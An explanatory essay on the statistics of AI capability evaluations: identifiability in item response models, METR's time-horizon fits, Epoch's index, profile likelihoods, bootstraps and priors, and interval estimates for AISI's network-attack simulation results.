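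*An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) explains why the difficulty persists in educational testing. The guess rate is the limit of the curve for an infinitely weak test-taker, and since no such person exists, any estimate of the rate is an extrapolation. The paper proposes a related model with a milder form of this problem, and measures how strongly the model's estimates depend on the prior, the probability distribution the analyst gives a parameter before seeing data. Increasing the number of questions from 4 to 40 left this dependence at 0.23 on the paper's measure. Increasing the number of test-takers from 1,000 to 64,000 cut it from 0.31 to 0.03, but few AI evaluations have even 1,000 agents.

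Analysts of AI benchmarks often set the guess rate themselves. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fit a model that also has a ceiling, the pass rate of an arbitrarily strong system. The model has about 80,000 parameters for 114 AI systems, and they warn of flat regions and several local optima. They first estimate the systems' abilities with the guess rate fixed at one half or one quarter, depending on the number of options, and the ceiling fixed at 1. They then hold the abilities fixed and estimate the guess rate and ceiling for each question. The first step assumes that the guess rate equals chance, but they free it in the second because a tempting wrong answer can push the true rate below chance.

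### Constraints that fix units and constraints that fix answers

Some constraints, such as setting one ability to zero, only define the scale, while others, such as setting a guess rate to one quarter, are factual claims that could be wrong. To tell which kind a constraint is, an analyst can replace it with another that fits the data equally well and recalculate the number to be reported. If the number stays the same, the constraint only defines the scale.

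Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty scale passes this test, since their time horizons don't depend on it. They replace log human time with a flexible increasing function f, called a spline, which all the AI systems share:

log-odds of success = αⱼ − β f(log₂ t),

where αⱼ is the ability of system j and t is the task's human time. Replacing f with 2f + 3, halving β and adding 1.5β to each αⱼ gives the same log-odds. To choose among these versions, they require f to equal log₂ t at the shortest and longest tasks in the suite. Their decision to give all systems one β is different, because it changes the predicted success rates and the results can count against it.

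The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, uses similar constraints on a larger scale. It gives AI systems comparable capability scores even when they took different benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They model a system's score on a benchmark as σ(a(C − D)), where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope. This is the two-parameter model with whole benchmarks in place of tasks. They had 1,324 scores for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings, and kept only systems with scores on at least four benchmarks so that the results would overlap.

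Ho and colleagues note both the free shift and the free scale, and remove them by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, they found a system's time horizon was roughly exp(3.69C − 4.58). If they had chosen units that halved every capability, the fitted coefficient would have been 7.38 instead of 3.69, and the predicted horizons would not have changed.

The current version of the index, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, uses different constraints. The difficulties add up to zero, which fixes the shift, and the slopes multiply to 1, which fixes the scale. Epoch AI then stretches the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150:

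index = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

A shift cancels in the differences and a change of scale cancels in the ratio, so the first pair of constraints can affect the index only through the priors.

The two anchors have no uncertainty of their own, by construction, and every other system's interval describes its position relative to them. If one plausible fit puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.0, GPT-5 at 2.0 and a newer system at 2.5, the newer system's index is 160. If another plausible fit changes only GPT-5's value, to 2.2, the newer system's index drops to 155, so part of its interval comes from uncertainty about GPT-5.

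Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that absolute values of the index are meaningless and that a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The second claim depends on the logistic curve, not only on the choice of units, because a curve of another shape could stretch some parts of the scale more than others.

An analysis can contain both kinds of constraint. In their work on scoring criteria, Chen and colleagues give the abilities a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and require positive slopes, which fixes the scale's zero, unit and direction. They also use a prior that keeps the slopes from differing too widely, which can change the estimates. They note that separate slopes are weakly identified when few systems have been tested.

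The slope is also more than a choice of units when another parameter can explain the same pattern. *CurveShift* (2026) tests whether AI systems from a later era do better on hard tasks than their general ability would predict, by adding a bonus for those systems on those tasks to a two-parameter model. But the later systems are also more able, so a steeper slope on hard tasks predicts much the same advantage, and the bonus can shrink or turn negative to compensate. If all the earlier systems had one ability and all the later systems another, a change in the bonus could exactly offset a change in the slope. Differences in ability within each era make it possible in principle to separate the two, but the paper found that its data did not do so reliably.

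### One agent and an unknown offset

METR's curve avoids the free shift because it uses measured human times to set the zero and unit of difficulty, independently of the agents' results. This lets it estimate a horizon from one agent. The advantage disappears if the human times may be off by an unknown amount.

Suppose an agent has capability c, and each task has a known demand d. An unknown offset δ applies to every task, perhaps because the raters who assigned the demands were all too lenient. The probability of success is

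p = σ(c − d − δ).

The agent passes 73% of tasks with a demand of 2, 50% of those with a demand of 3 and 27% of those with a demand of 4. All three results give c − δ = 3, so the capability c could be 3 with no offset, or 4 with an offset δ of 1.

The information matrix confirms this. Each run adds p(1 − p) to both diagonal entries and subtracts it from the other two. With 100 runs at each demand, the matrix is

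| | c | δ |
|---|---|---|
| c | 64 | −64 |
| δ | −64 | 64 |

The second row is the first with its signs reversed, so the rank is one. Another 300 runs would turn each 64 into about 129, but the rank would still be one.

Knowing c − δ is enough to predict the agent's success on further tasks rated by the same people. It doesn't let us predict success on tasks with a different offset or determine whether the agent has the capability that the rating scale describes. A second agent with the same offset adds one result, c₂ − δ, and one unknown, c₂. We can then recover the difference between the two capabilities, but still not their level.

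### A capability profile from one agent's results

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) face this problem with eight capabilities at once. They want to measure an AI system's strength in areas such as language, planning and social cognition, so that an employer can match it to jobs. Their battery has 19,535 questions from 22 existing benchmarks. Two AI systems rated how much each question demands of each capability, from 0 (not required) to 5. The researchers averaged the ratings and merged capabilities that questions tended to demand together.

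For each capability k that question j requires, the model compares the agent's capability cₖ with the demand Dⱼₖ:

margin mⱼₖ = cₖ − λDⱼₖ.

Capabilities that the question doesn't require drop out. The model combines the remaining margins, adds an intercept α, and turns the total into a probability of success, σ(α + combined margin). The simplest rule for combining margins is to average them, which lets a strength make up for a weakness. The paper prefers a "soft minimum", which gives more weight to the weakest margin. With the setting it adopts, the rule amounts to

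odds of failure = e^(−α) × average of e^(−m) over the required capabilities.

Suppose a question requires two capabilities, the agent's margins are 2 and −1, and α is zero. Averaging the margins gives 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance of success. The soft minimum gives odds of failure of 1.43, which correspond to a 41% chance of success.

The paper sets the slope λ to 1 for all capabilities and gives each margin a weight, or discrimination, of 1. For a single agent, that leaves eight capabilities and the intercept to estimate. One reason for these choices, given in the paper's appendix, is that results from one agent cannot separate the slope, the discrimination or the intercept from the capabilities that can offset changes in them.

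The intercept α cannot be estimated separately from an agent's overall capability, because adding 1 to all eight capabilities and subtracting 1 from α leaves every prediction unchanged. So the results can show that an agent is better at language than at planning, but not how capable it is overall.

The appendix's claim about the slope is too strong. Questions at a single level of demand could not determine the slope, just as a suite of one-hour tasks could not, but two levels are enough in principle when a capability is tested by itself. In practice, the battery's questions vary little in demand, since 97% of them have a language demand of about 1 or 2 and none reaches 5 on any capability.

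If the discrimination κ is also estimated, κ, c and λ can't be recovered separately. The margin becomes κ(c − λD), and doubling κ while halving c and λ leaves it exactly the same at every level of demand D. Fixing either κ or λ at 1 removes this ambiguity.

Giving all capabilities the same slope still assumes that one step up the language scale adds as much difficulty to a question as one step up the planning scale. Even the profile's shape depends on how the raters' scales are numbered. If every level above zero on the object permanence scale were numbered one higher, the estimate for that capability would rise by 1 with no change in the agent's answers.

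Whether the parameters can be recovered also depends on how the model combines margins. Almost every question in the battery requires both language and "information integration and control", a group that includes working memory. If the model averages the margins, raising one of these capabilities by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves its predictions for these questions unchanged, so the results determine only the sum of the two capabilities.

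Prunty and colleagues tested whether they could recover the known capabilities of 20 simulated agents. With averaging, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.67 for language and 0.61 for information integration. Splitting the sum of two independent capabilities equally between them would give a correlation of about 0.71, even with no other information about either one. A recovery test can therefore give a fairly high correlation for a parameter that isn't identifiable.

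With the soft minimum, the correlations rose to 0.90 and 0.83, because the effect of each capability now depends on the demand in a different way. The information that separates the two capabilities comes from the rule. The simulated agents followed the same rule that the analysis assumed, so the test shows that the method works if the rule is true. The paper leaves the question of whether real tasks follow the rule to future work.

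Prunty and colleagues deal with the intercept by giving all agents the same one. In their simulations, the correlation between true and estimated overall levels was 0.12 with a separate intercept for each agent and 0.98 with a shared one. The correlation for the shape of the profile was 0.92 in both cases. The scores meant for employers put pairs of agents in the right order 53% of the time with separate intercepts, barely better than chance, and 90% of the time with a shared one.

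Sharing the intercept makes comparisons possible by assuming that agents differ only in their capabilities. If an awkward answer format made one agent do worse on every question, the model would give that agent lower estimates for every capability.

It also leaves the overall level undetermined, since 1 can be added to every capability of every agent and subtracted from the shared intercept. A correlation between agents can't detect this shift, because it ignores any amount added to them all. The prior fixes the level by centring each capability on 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and leaving the intercept much freer. The paper's estimates for six real AI systems from Google and OpenAI average 3.02 over all systems and capabilities. Six much stronger systems, fitted by themselves, would also average about 3, so the paper rightly warns against comparing overall levels between separately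 fitted groups.

Its appendix proposes a larger analysis in which many agents share the slopes, weights and intercept, and each agent's capabilities come from a common population distribution. This could test whether one slope suits every capability and would place all agents on one scale. Even with many agents, doubling a capability's weight while halving its slope and every agent's value for it would leave the model's predictions unchanged, so the analyst would have to fix a unit, for example by setting the population variance to 1.

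### Answers and reasoning length across many systems

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, take this population approach and prove what it can recover. Their model, LaRT, uses the length of an AI system's chain of thought as well as whether its answer is correct. For system i and question j,

probability of a correct answer = Φ(aⱼθᵢ + bⱼ),

log of reasoning length = ωⱼ − φⱼsᵢ + random noise.

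Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which is similar in shape to the logistic. The system has ability θ and "speed" s, where a faster system writes less. Here a higher bⱼ means an easier question. Each question also has a typical reasoning length ωⱼ, a sensitivity to ability aⱼ and a sensitivity to speed φⱼ. Across the population of systems, θ and s are jointly normal with means of 0, variances of 1 and an unknown correlation ρ.

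The means and variances fix the zero and unit of each scale. The theorem also assumes that the answers to at least three questions depend on ability, and that the reasoning lengths of at least three depend on speed. The aⱼ and the φⱼ must each have a positive sum, which rules out reversing the scales. Under these conditions, no two different sets of values for the question parameters and ρ give the same distribution of answers and lengths.

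The need for three questions comes from how the proof uses correlations. If a question's link to ability has strength l, the underlying correlation between two questions is the product of their strengths. Two questions give one product for two unknowns. Three questions give three products, which is enough. If the correlations are 0.48 between questions 1 and 2, 0.40 between 1 and 3, and 0.30 between 2 and 3, then

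l₁² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64,

so l₁ is 0.8, and the others are 0.6 and 0.5. Making all three negative gives the same products, hence the condition on the sign.

These correlations exist only across systems, so the proof doesn't help an evaluator who has a single agent and no earlier results. The proof covers the parameters of the questions and the population. Xu and colleagues estimate each system's ability in a second step, and that estimate becomes more precise as the system answers more questions.

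Reasoning length makes the ability estimate more precise still. The estimate's precision is the information from the answers plus a population term, 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between ability and speed. This term is 1 when ρ = 0 and 2.8 when ρ = −0.8, the value in the paper's simulations. On four mathematics benchmarks, more able systems wrote longer chains of thought, and the estimated correlation was strongly negative. The added precision depends on a new system following the same pattern. If the system had learned to reach correct answers with much less text, the statistical model would tend to underestimate its ability, especially when it had answered few questions.

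## Finding trade-offs in a fit to few runs

Even if a statistical model passes the check on paper, the results may barely constrain its parameters. With few runs, a long horizon with a shallow slope may fit about as well as a short horizon with a steep one. The example below is small enough to recompute in a spreadsheet.

### Twelve runs

An agent attempts twelve separate tasks once each, four at each of three lengths. It passes all four of the 15-minute tasks, three of the 1-hour tasks and three of the 4-hour tasks. The fitted curve is

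log-odds of success = s × log₂(h/t),

where t is the task's human time, h is the 50% horizon and s is the slope per doubling.

The curve with the highest likelihood has to match the results in two ways. It must predict ten successes in total, and one more success at 15 minutes than at 4 hours. Only one curve does both. It has a horizon of 12.4 hours and a slope of 0.50, and it predicts success rates of 94.4%, 86.1% and 69.4% at the three lengths. Its log-likelihood is

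4 ln 0.944 + 3 ln 0.861 + ln 0.139 + 3 ln 0.694 + ln 0.306 = −4.93.

The table compares this curve with three others. The "loss" is how far a curve's log-likelihood falls below −4.93. The last column gives the probability of getting exactly these results if the curve were true.

| 50% horizon | Slope | Success at 15 min, 1 h, 4 h | 80% horizon | Loss | Probability of these results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
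| 5.7 hours | 0.70 | 96%, 85%, 59% | 1.4 hours | 0.11 | 10.4% |
| 12.4 hours | 0.50 | 94%, 86%, 69% | 1.8 hours | 0 | 11.5% |
| 256 hours | 0.22 | 90%, 85%, 79% | 3.2 hours | 0.15 | 9.9% |
| none | 0 | 83%, 83%, 83% | none | 0.47 | 7.2% |

An agent with a horizon of 5.7 hours and one with a horizon of 256 hours (more than six weeks of full-time work) would produce these results almost equally often. Even an agent that passed 83% of tasks at every length, and so had no 50% horizon, would produce them more than half as often as the best-fitting agent.

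The curves nearly agree at 1 hour, in the middle of the tested range, and separate beyond 4 hours. At 16 hours the three falling curves predict success rates of 26%, 45% and 71%, so runs at that length would help distinguish them.

### Profile likelihood

The table gives only a few points on a continuous trade-off. A *profile likelihood* traces the whole of it:

1. Fix the horizon at some value.
2. Find the slope that fits best with the horizon held there, and record the log-likelihood.
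3. Repeat for many horizons, and plot the loss against the horizon.

A 95% interval contains every horizon whose loss is below 1.92, which is half of 3.84, the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. For the twelve runs, the loss is zero at a horizon of 12.4 hours and reaches 1.92 when the horizon falls to about 1.7 hours. As the horizon increases above 12.4 hours, the loss rises towards 0.47, the loss of the flat line, and never goes higher. The interval therefore starts at about 1.7 hours and has no upper limit.

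Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2009), in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*, proposed this pattern as the definition of practical non-identifiability, where the likelihood has a single best value but the interval around it extends to infinity in at least one direction. If a parameter is structurally non-identifiable, its profile is flat. Raue and colleagues developed the method for models of chemical reactions in cells, but it works wherever there is a likelihood to maximize.

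The 1.92 cut-off comes from large-sample theory, so with twelve runs it is approximate. There are only 125 possible sets of pass counts (five at each length), so we can check the cut-off exactly for any assumed agent. If the agent's true horizon were 12.4 hours and its slope 0.50, the interval would contain the true horizon about 96% of the time, provided the fit excludes rising curves. Other true values would give other percentages. The interval's lack of an upper limit doesn't depend on the exact cut-off, because 0.47 is far below 1.92. Even a 68% interval, with a cut-off of 0.5, would have no upper limit.

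Convention partly determines how flat a profile must be before a parameter counts as non-identifiable. *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* describes this as a question of degree, with the threshold left to the analyst. Publishing the profile is more informative than reporting only whether it crossed the threshold.

A profile of one parameter also doesn't show which other parameters compensate for changes in it. *Parameter Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Systems Biology Models* (2019) points out that if the data determine only the ratio of two parameters, the profiles make both look unidentifiable and don't show that the ratio is known. Recording the best-fitting values of the other parameters at each step of the profile reveals the trade-off. In the twelve-run example, the best-fitting slope falls steadily as the horizon rises.

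### Profiling the quantity to be reported

From the first row of the table to the third, the 50% horizon grows by a factor of 45, while the 80% horizon only grows from 1.4 to 3.2 hours. The 80% horizons are similar because all three curves reach 80% inside the tested range. But each curve is the best fit for one chosen value of the 50% horizon. Other curves that fit nearly as well have very different 80% horizons, so the twelve runs don't determine the 80% horizon well.

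To test the 80% horizon, the analyst has to fix it at each possible value and find the best curve for that value. Kreutz, Raue and Timmer (2011), in *Likelihood based observability analysis and confidence intervals for predictions of dynamic models*, call this a *prediction profile likelihood*. A nearly flat line can stay close to 80% at every tested length, and a tiny slope is enough to make it cross 80% at one minute, or at a thousand hours, without noticeably changing the predictions in between. Such a line loses only 0.52. Every 80% horizon, however short or long, therefore has a loss of at most 0.52, so the 95% interval has no limit in either direction.

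The same calculation for the success rate on 1-hour tasks gives an interval from 59% to 99%, which is still wide but has useful limits at both ends. For this agent, an evaluator could report a success rate at 1 hour and a lower limit on the 50% horizon, but not an upper limit on either horizon.

Even that lower limit depends on the logistic curve. All four runs at 15 minutes passed, which would happen with probability 1 in 16 if the true success rate were 50%, so a two-sided test at the 5% level could not rule out 50% even at that length. The profile excludes horizons below 1.7 hours only because the curve links the results at all three lengths. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* tried a method on METR's data that relies less on tasks of very different lengths. The method estimates the success rate at each length on a fine grid from tasks of similar length, and keeps that length in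 the interval if the estimate is compatible with 50%. The intervals were generally a bit wider than METR's, but the overall trend was similar.

### Stiff and sloppy directions

A plot of the likelihood shows the trade-off when a model has two parameters, but with twenty, an analyst needs another way to find the combinations that the data barely constrain. The analyst can compute the eigenvectors of the information matrix at the best fit. Each eigenvector is a direction of change in the parameters, and its eigenvalue measures how sharply the likelihood falls in that direction. Directions with large eigenvalues are called *stiff*, and those with small eigenvalues are called *sloppy*.

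For the twelve runs, with both parameters on a log scale, the information matrix is

| | log h | log s |
|---|---|---|
| log h | 0.81 | 1.57 |
| log s | 1.57 | 3.85 |

The matrix has eigenvalues 4.52 and 0.14. Based on the matrix, a step in the sloppy direction that doubles the horizon and cuts the slope by 25% would lower the log-likelihood by 0.04. An equally large step in the stiff direction, which doubles the slope and lengthens the horizon by a third, would lower it by 1.3.

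In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues examined 17 published models of living cells. The eigenvalues were very uneven in every model, and in all but one the largest was more than a million times the smallest. Earlier researchers had fitted one of the models, which had 48 parameters, to 68 data points. The 95% interval for every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50, yet the fitted model made usefully precise predictions, and experiments confirmed some of them. Gutenkunst and colleagues concluded that modellers should pay more attention to predictions than to parameters.

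That advice helps less with time horizons. A sloppy fit can still constrain a prediction such as the success rate on 1-hour tasks. But a 12-hour horizon is both a parameter and a prediction about tasks three times as long as any in the data, where changing the parameters in the sloppy direction affects predictions the most.

A very sloppy direction also does not prove that a parameter is unidentifiable. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto, 2014) distinguishes sloppiness from unidentifiability. Suppose the agent had made 4,000 runs at each length instead of four, on separate tasks, and the results had followed the best-fitting curve. One eigenvalue would still be 31 times the other, but the 95% interval for the horizon would be about 10.7 to 14.4 hours. The ratio only compares the two directions. How well the data constrain the weaker one depends on the size of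 its eigenvalue, which grows with the number of runs.

The ratio also depends on the choice of scale. With the same twelve runs, it becomes about 200 if the analyst measures the horizon in doublings and uses the slope instead of its logarithm. The matrix describes the likelihood only near the best fit, so when a trade-off curves, the matrix's straight directions match it only near that point. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that in models with many parameters, each eigenvector often mixed many of them, which made the eigenvectors a poor guide to simplifying the model.

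### Standard errors and bootstraps

Most fitting programs report standard errors calculated from the same matrix. For the twelve runs, the standard error of the log horizon gives a 95% interval from 6 minutes to about 1,500 hours. If the program works in hours instead of log hours, the same fit gives an interval from −47 to 72 hours. Both intervals have a finite upper limit that the data do not support, and a lower limit far below the profile's 1.7 hours.

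The standard error comes from approximating the loss by a parabola, which keeps rising on both sides and so always crosses the cut-off. A parabola cannot represent a loss that levels off at 0.47. Raue and colleagues found the same problem when they applied the profile method to a signalling pathway in cells. The profile put no upper limit on the rate at which a protein complex enters the nucleus, whereas the parabola gave a limit about four times the best estimate. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) notes that profile intervals can be asymmetric and do not change when the analyst switches to a log scale.

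A bootstrap seems safer because it refits the curve to redrawn data instead of relying on its shape at one point. Suppose we redraw four runs at each length, with replacement, from the twelve results. All four 15-minute runs passed, so every redrawn set has four passes there, and the bootstrap treats success at 15 minutes as certain. What happens next depends mainly on the 4-hour runs:

- In 32% of redrawn sets, all four 4-hour runs are passes. The best curve is then flat, or every run in the set is a pass, and there is no finite horizon.
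- In another 22%, all the 1-hour runs are passes and the 4-hour runs include some failures. In almost all of these sets, the best curve drops vertically at 4 hours, so the estimated horizon is exactly 4 hours.
- The remaining 46% give horizons of 12.4 hours or less.

If the analyst counts the sets in the first group as infinite horizons, the bootstrap correctly gives no upper limit. Discarding them as failed fits gives an upper limit of 12.4 hours, the original estimate. A program that keeps them without special treatment may return an enormous horizon or a tiny one, depending on whether rounding error makes the slope slightly positive or negative. Anyone reading a bootstrap interval from few runs should ask how many fits failed and how the analyst handled them.

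In *Uncertainty Analysis for Non-identifiable Dynamical Systems*, Fröhlich, Theis and Hasenauer (2014) tested two models, again of dynamical systems, and found that bootstraps and information-matrix methods both gave misleading results for structurally non-identifiable parameters. In the twelve-run example the parameters are identifiable in principle, but both methods still give misleading results.

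METR's bootstrap uses far more data, but its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 has a similar shape. The estimate is 12 hours and the interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the upper limit is much further from the estimate than the lower one, even on a log scale. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, attributes this to the system's success on some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few failures to use in bounding its ability.

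### Posterior plots

A Bayesian analysis combines the likelihood with a prior to give a *posterior*, the probability distribution over the parameters after seeing the data. Analysts usually explore it by using a computer to draw thousands of sets of parameter values, with more draws where the posterior is higher. For the twelve runs, a scatter plot of the draws, with horizon against slope, would show a long curved band from short horizons with steep slopes to long horizons with shallow ones. Separate histograms for each parameter would not show this relationship. With many parameters, even plots of every pair can miss a trade-off that involves three or more.

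A posterior plot can also mislead readers about how much the data contributed. Suppose the prior spreads its probability evenly over doublings of the horizon and of the slope. However many times the horizon doubles beyond 12.4 hours, some slope still makes the results at least 62% as probable as the best-fitting curve does. The share of the posterior at very long horizons then depends heavily on where the prior stops, and a plot of the posterior alone doesn't show this dependence.

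Raue, Kreutz and colleagues observed the effect in a ten-parameter model of how cells respond to the hormone erythropoietin (*Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology*, 2012). The initial data did not constrain all the parameters, so they limited the prior for each to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵. For one rate, the best fit was near 10^−1.8, but most draws were above 1, where the profile was low but flat over a wide range. When they added measurements that made all the parameters identifiable, the draws moved close to the original best fit.

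In that case the profile was the better guide, but nothing guarantees this. A long plateau means that the data are compatible with all the values along it, and the true value could have been any of them. This is a reason to draw the profile before sampling from the posterior, as the paper recommends. A narrower prior would make the plot look tidier, but Wieland and colleagues warn that informative priors mask non-identifiability and should reflect real prior knowledge. An analyst who fixes the slope at 0.6 gets a horizon of about 9 hours from the twelve runs, but that result depends on a slope that can't be determined from the runs.

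### Simulating agents with known horizons

The most direct way to test a method is to apply it to data with a known answer. The analyst chooses a horizon and a slope, simulates results for the planned runs, fits the curve to them, and repeats this many times. Large evaluations need random simulation, but with twelve runs the analyst can calculate the exact probability of each of the 125 possible sets of pass counts.

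Suppose the true horizon is 12.4 hours and the true slope is 0.50. The fit gives no finite horizon in 32% of cases, because the agent does at least as well at 4 hours as at 15 minutes. In another 34%, the best-fitting curve is a vertical drop somewhere between 15 minutes and 4 hours. The fitted horizon is within a factor of two of the true one in only 17% of all cases.

However capable the agent is, this evaluation can never return a finite estimate above 12.4 hours, because the results in the example give the longest horizon of any set that produces a falling curve. If the true horizon were 256 hours and the slope 0.22, 54% of cases would give no finite horizon, and the other 46% would give an estimate at least 20 times too short. An average of only the finite estimates would look stable but be badly wrong, so a report on a recovery test should include the failed fits.

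A good result from such a test applies only to the values the analyst tried. A design that recovers a 1-hour horizon may fail at 12 hours, so the simulated agents should cover the full range of plausible answers. Like the recovery test by Prunty and colleagues, a simulation also can't show that real success rates follow a different curve, or that runs on related tasks tend to fail together, unless the analyst builds those features into the artificial data.

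### Results that carry the estimate

Unlike these methods, an influence check shows which results the estimate depends on. It involves changing or removing some of the data and fitting the curve again. The table gives the new estimates for the twelve-run example when one result is changed at a time.

| Change | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| No change | 12.4 hours |
| One 15-minute pass becomes a failure | none (flat at 75%) |
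| One 1-hour pass becomes a failure | 10.3 hours |
| The 1-hour failure becomes a pass | 4 hours (vertical drop) |
| One 4-hour pass becomes a failure | 3.5 hours |
| The 4-hour failure becomes a pass | none (flat at 92%) |

Two of these changes move the estimate in the wrong direction. A worse result at 15 minutes removes the horizon, and a better result at 1 hour cuts the horizon by two-thirds. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 similarly fell when all the short tasks were counted as successes.

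In a larger suite, it makes sense to remove whole groups of tasks that might share a problem. METR did this with the 34 of its 228 tasks that are public online, since an AI system might have seen them in training. They include all five from RE-Bench, a set of long AI research tasks. Leaving out all 34 changed the 50% horizon by 5 to 10% in either direction for most systems, but for Claude Opus 4.6 the horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

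Nearly all of that fall came from a few tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, the previous version, had passed every run on all but six of the public tasks, and four of those six were from RE-Bench. Its success rates on those four were 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on three of them and 86% on the other.

The new system may have learned from the published tasks, it may be unusually good at optimization, or it may have been lucky on a few long tasks. Anthropic, which develops both systems, told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the system had memorized the RE-Bench tasks. METR also notes that the system does well on other optimization tasks. METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

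Every RE-Bench task is public, so removing the public tasks removes all of RE-Bench. A drop in the estimate could therefore reflect either prior exposure or the type of task. Unpublished tasks of the same kind would separate the two explanations. The private-only estimate is still well inside the published interval.

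## When a prior, a penalty or a fixed value supplies the answer

When the likelihood is nearly flat, anything else that enters the fit can determine the estimate. In the twelve-run example, an analyst might fix the slope at a value that fit earlier agents well and estimate only the horizon. The table shows the results for three fixed slopes.

| Slope per doubling, fixed at | Best-fitting 50% horizon | 95% interval | Probability of these results |
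|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7.4 hours | 1.7 to 50 hours | 10.9% |
| 0.5 | 12.4 hours | 1.8 to 180 hours | 11.5% |
| 0.3 | 50 hours | 2.1 to 3,900 hours | 10.8% |

The three fits are almost equally good, but the horizon changes by a factor of nearly seven between them. When the slope was left free, the interval had no upper limit. Each fixed slope produces one, and a reader who sees only "1.7 to 50 hours" can't tell that the 50-hour limit comes from fixing the slope.

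An analyst may have good reasons to fix the slope. In METR's tests, a single slope for all agents predicted left-out tasks better than separate slopes did. But the twelve runs can't show whether this agent shares that slope, so the horizon is only as reliable as the evidence from the other agents.

### METR's penalty on steep curves

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fits included a milder version of the same thing by mistake. Instead of maximizing the likelihood alone, the program chose the h and β that maximized

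C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²,

with C set to 10. The second term lowers the score of steep curves, so every fitted curve came out slightly too shallow.

A shallower curve still has to predict about the right number of passes overall, so it pivots around the middle of the tested range, predicting fewer passes on short tasks and more on long ones. This lengthens a strong agent's estimated horizon, as failures on very short tasks also do. A weak agent's estimated horizon shrinks because its 50% point is towards the short end of the range, where the curve is too low.

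If each of the twelve runs has a weight of 1, the same formula lowers the slope from 0.50 to 0.45 and raises the horizon from 12.4 to 15.9 hours. For a weak agent with the mirror-image results (one pass at 15 minutes, one at 1 hour and none at 4 hours), the penalty lowers the horizon from 4.8 to 3.8 minutes.

On METR's data, removing the penalty lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier systems less. The penalty had generally lowered 80% horizons, because it made the curve shallower, which puts the 80% point further below the 50% point. METR left the penalty in its code but made it negligible by raising C to 100,000.

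A penalty of this kind is equivalent to a prior. With weights of 1 and C at 10, the formula finds the peak of the posterior under a normal prior for β with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.2. This prior raised the twelve-run horizon by 28%, even though it is wide compared with a typical β of 0.87. The mean of 0 is also odd, because a β of 0 describes an agent for which task length makes no difference. METR says that pulling slopes towards zero was not well motivated, and that pulling them towards their average could make sense.

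The strength of the penalty depends on the scale of the weights as well as on C. If each of the twelve runs had a weight of one-twelfth, the same C of 10 would give a horizon of about 210 hours.

### A success rate from ten runs

A prior can matter just as much when there is only one number to estimate. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI systems on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first system to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later found that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same system) finished in 6 of 10.

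The usual error bar for a success rate r from n runs is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

The usual 95% confidence interval for a pass rate relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this interval is unreliable when there are few results. If an agent fails all ten runs, the observed pass rate and the width of the interval are both zero, which would mean that success is impossible, though ten failures can't prove that. With one pass in ten, the interval runs from −9% to 29%. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals in their simulations contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For ten runs and a true rate of 10%, the figure is 65%, because the agent fails all ten runs more than a third of the time. Bootstrapping ten failures also gives an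 interval of zero width.

A Bayesian interval avoids this but needs a prior. A beta distribution, Beta(a, b), is convenient because the posterior after s passes and f failures is Beta(a + s, b + f). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). A sceptic who had seen earlier systems fail might choose Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10% and is equivalent to the uniform prior updated on eight failures.

| Result | Normal approximation | Uniform prior | Sceptical prior |
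|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 61% | 6% to 40% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 16% to 57% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 18% |

The last row is also a real case. AISI also gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten attempts each, and neither finished. Under the uniform prior, those results are compatible with a success rate of one in four. After a hundred failures, the choice of prior would hardly matter, because the upper limits would be 3.6% and 3.3%.

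These intervals cover only repeated attempts by one agent on one network, and AISI notes that its simulation had no active defenders. They differ from the shaded bands in AISI's chart of steps completed, which run from the worst attempt to the best and so can't narrow as attempts are added.

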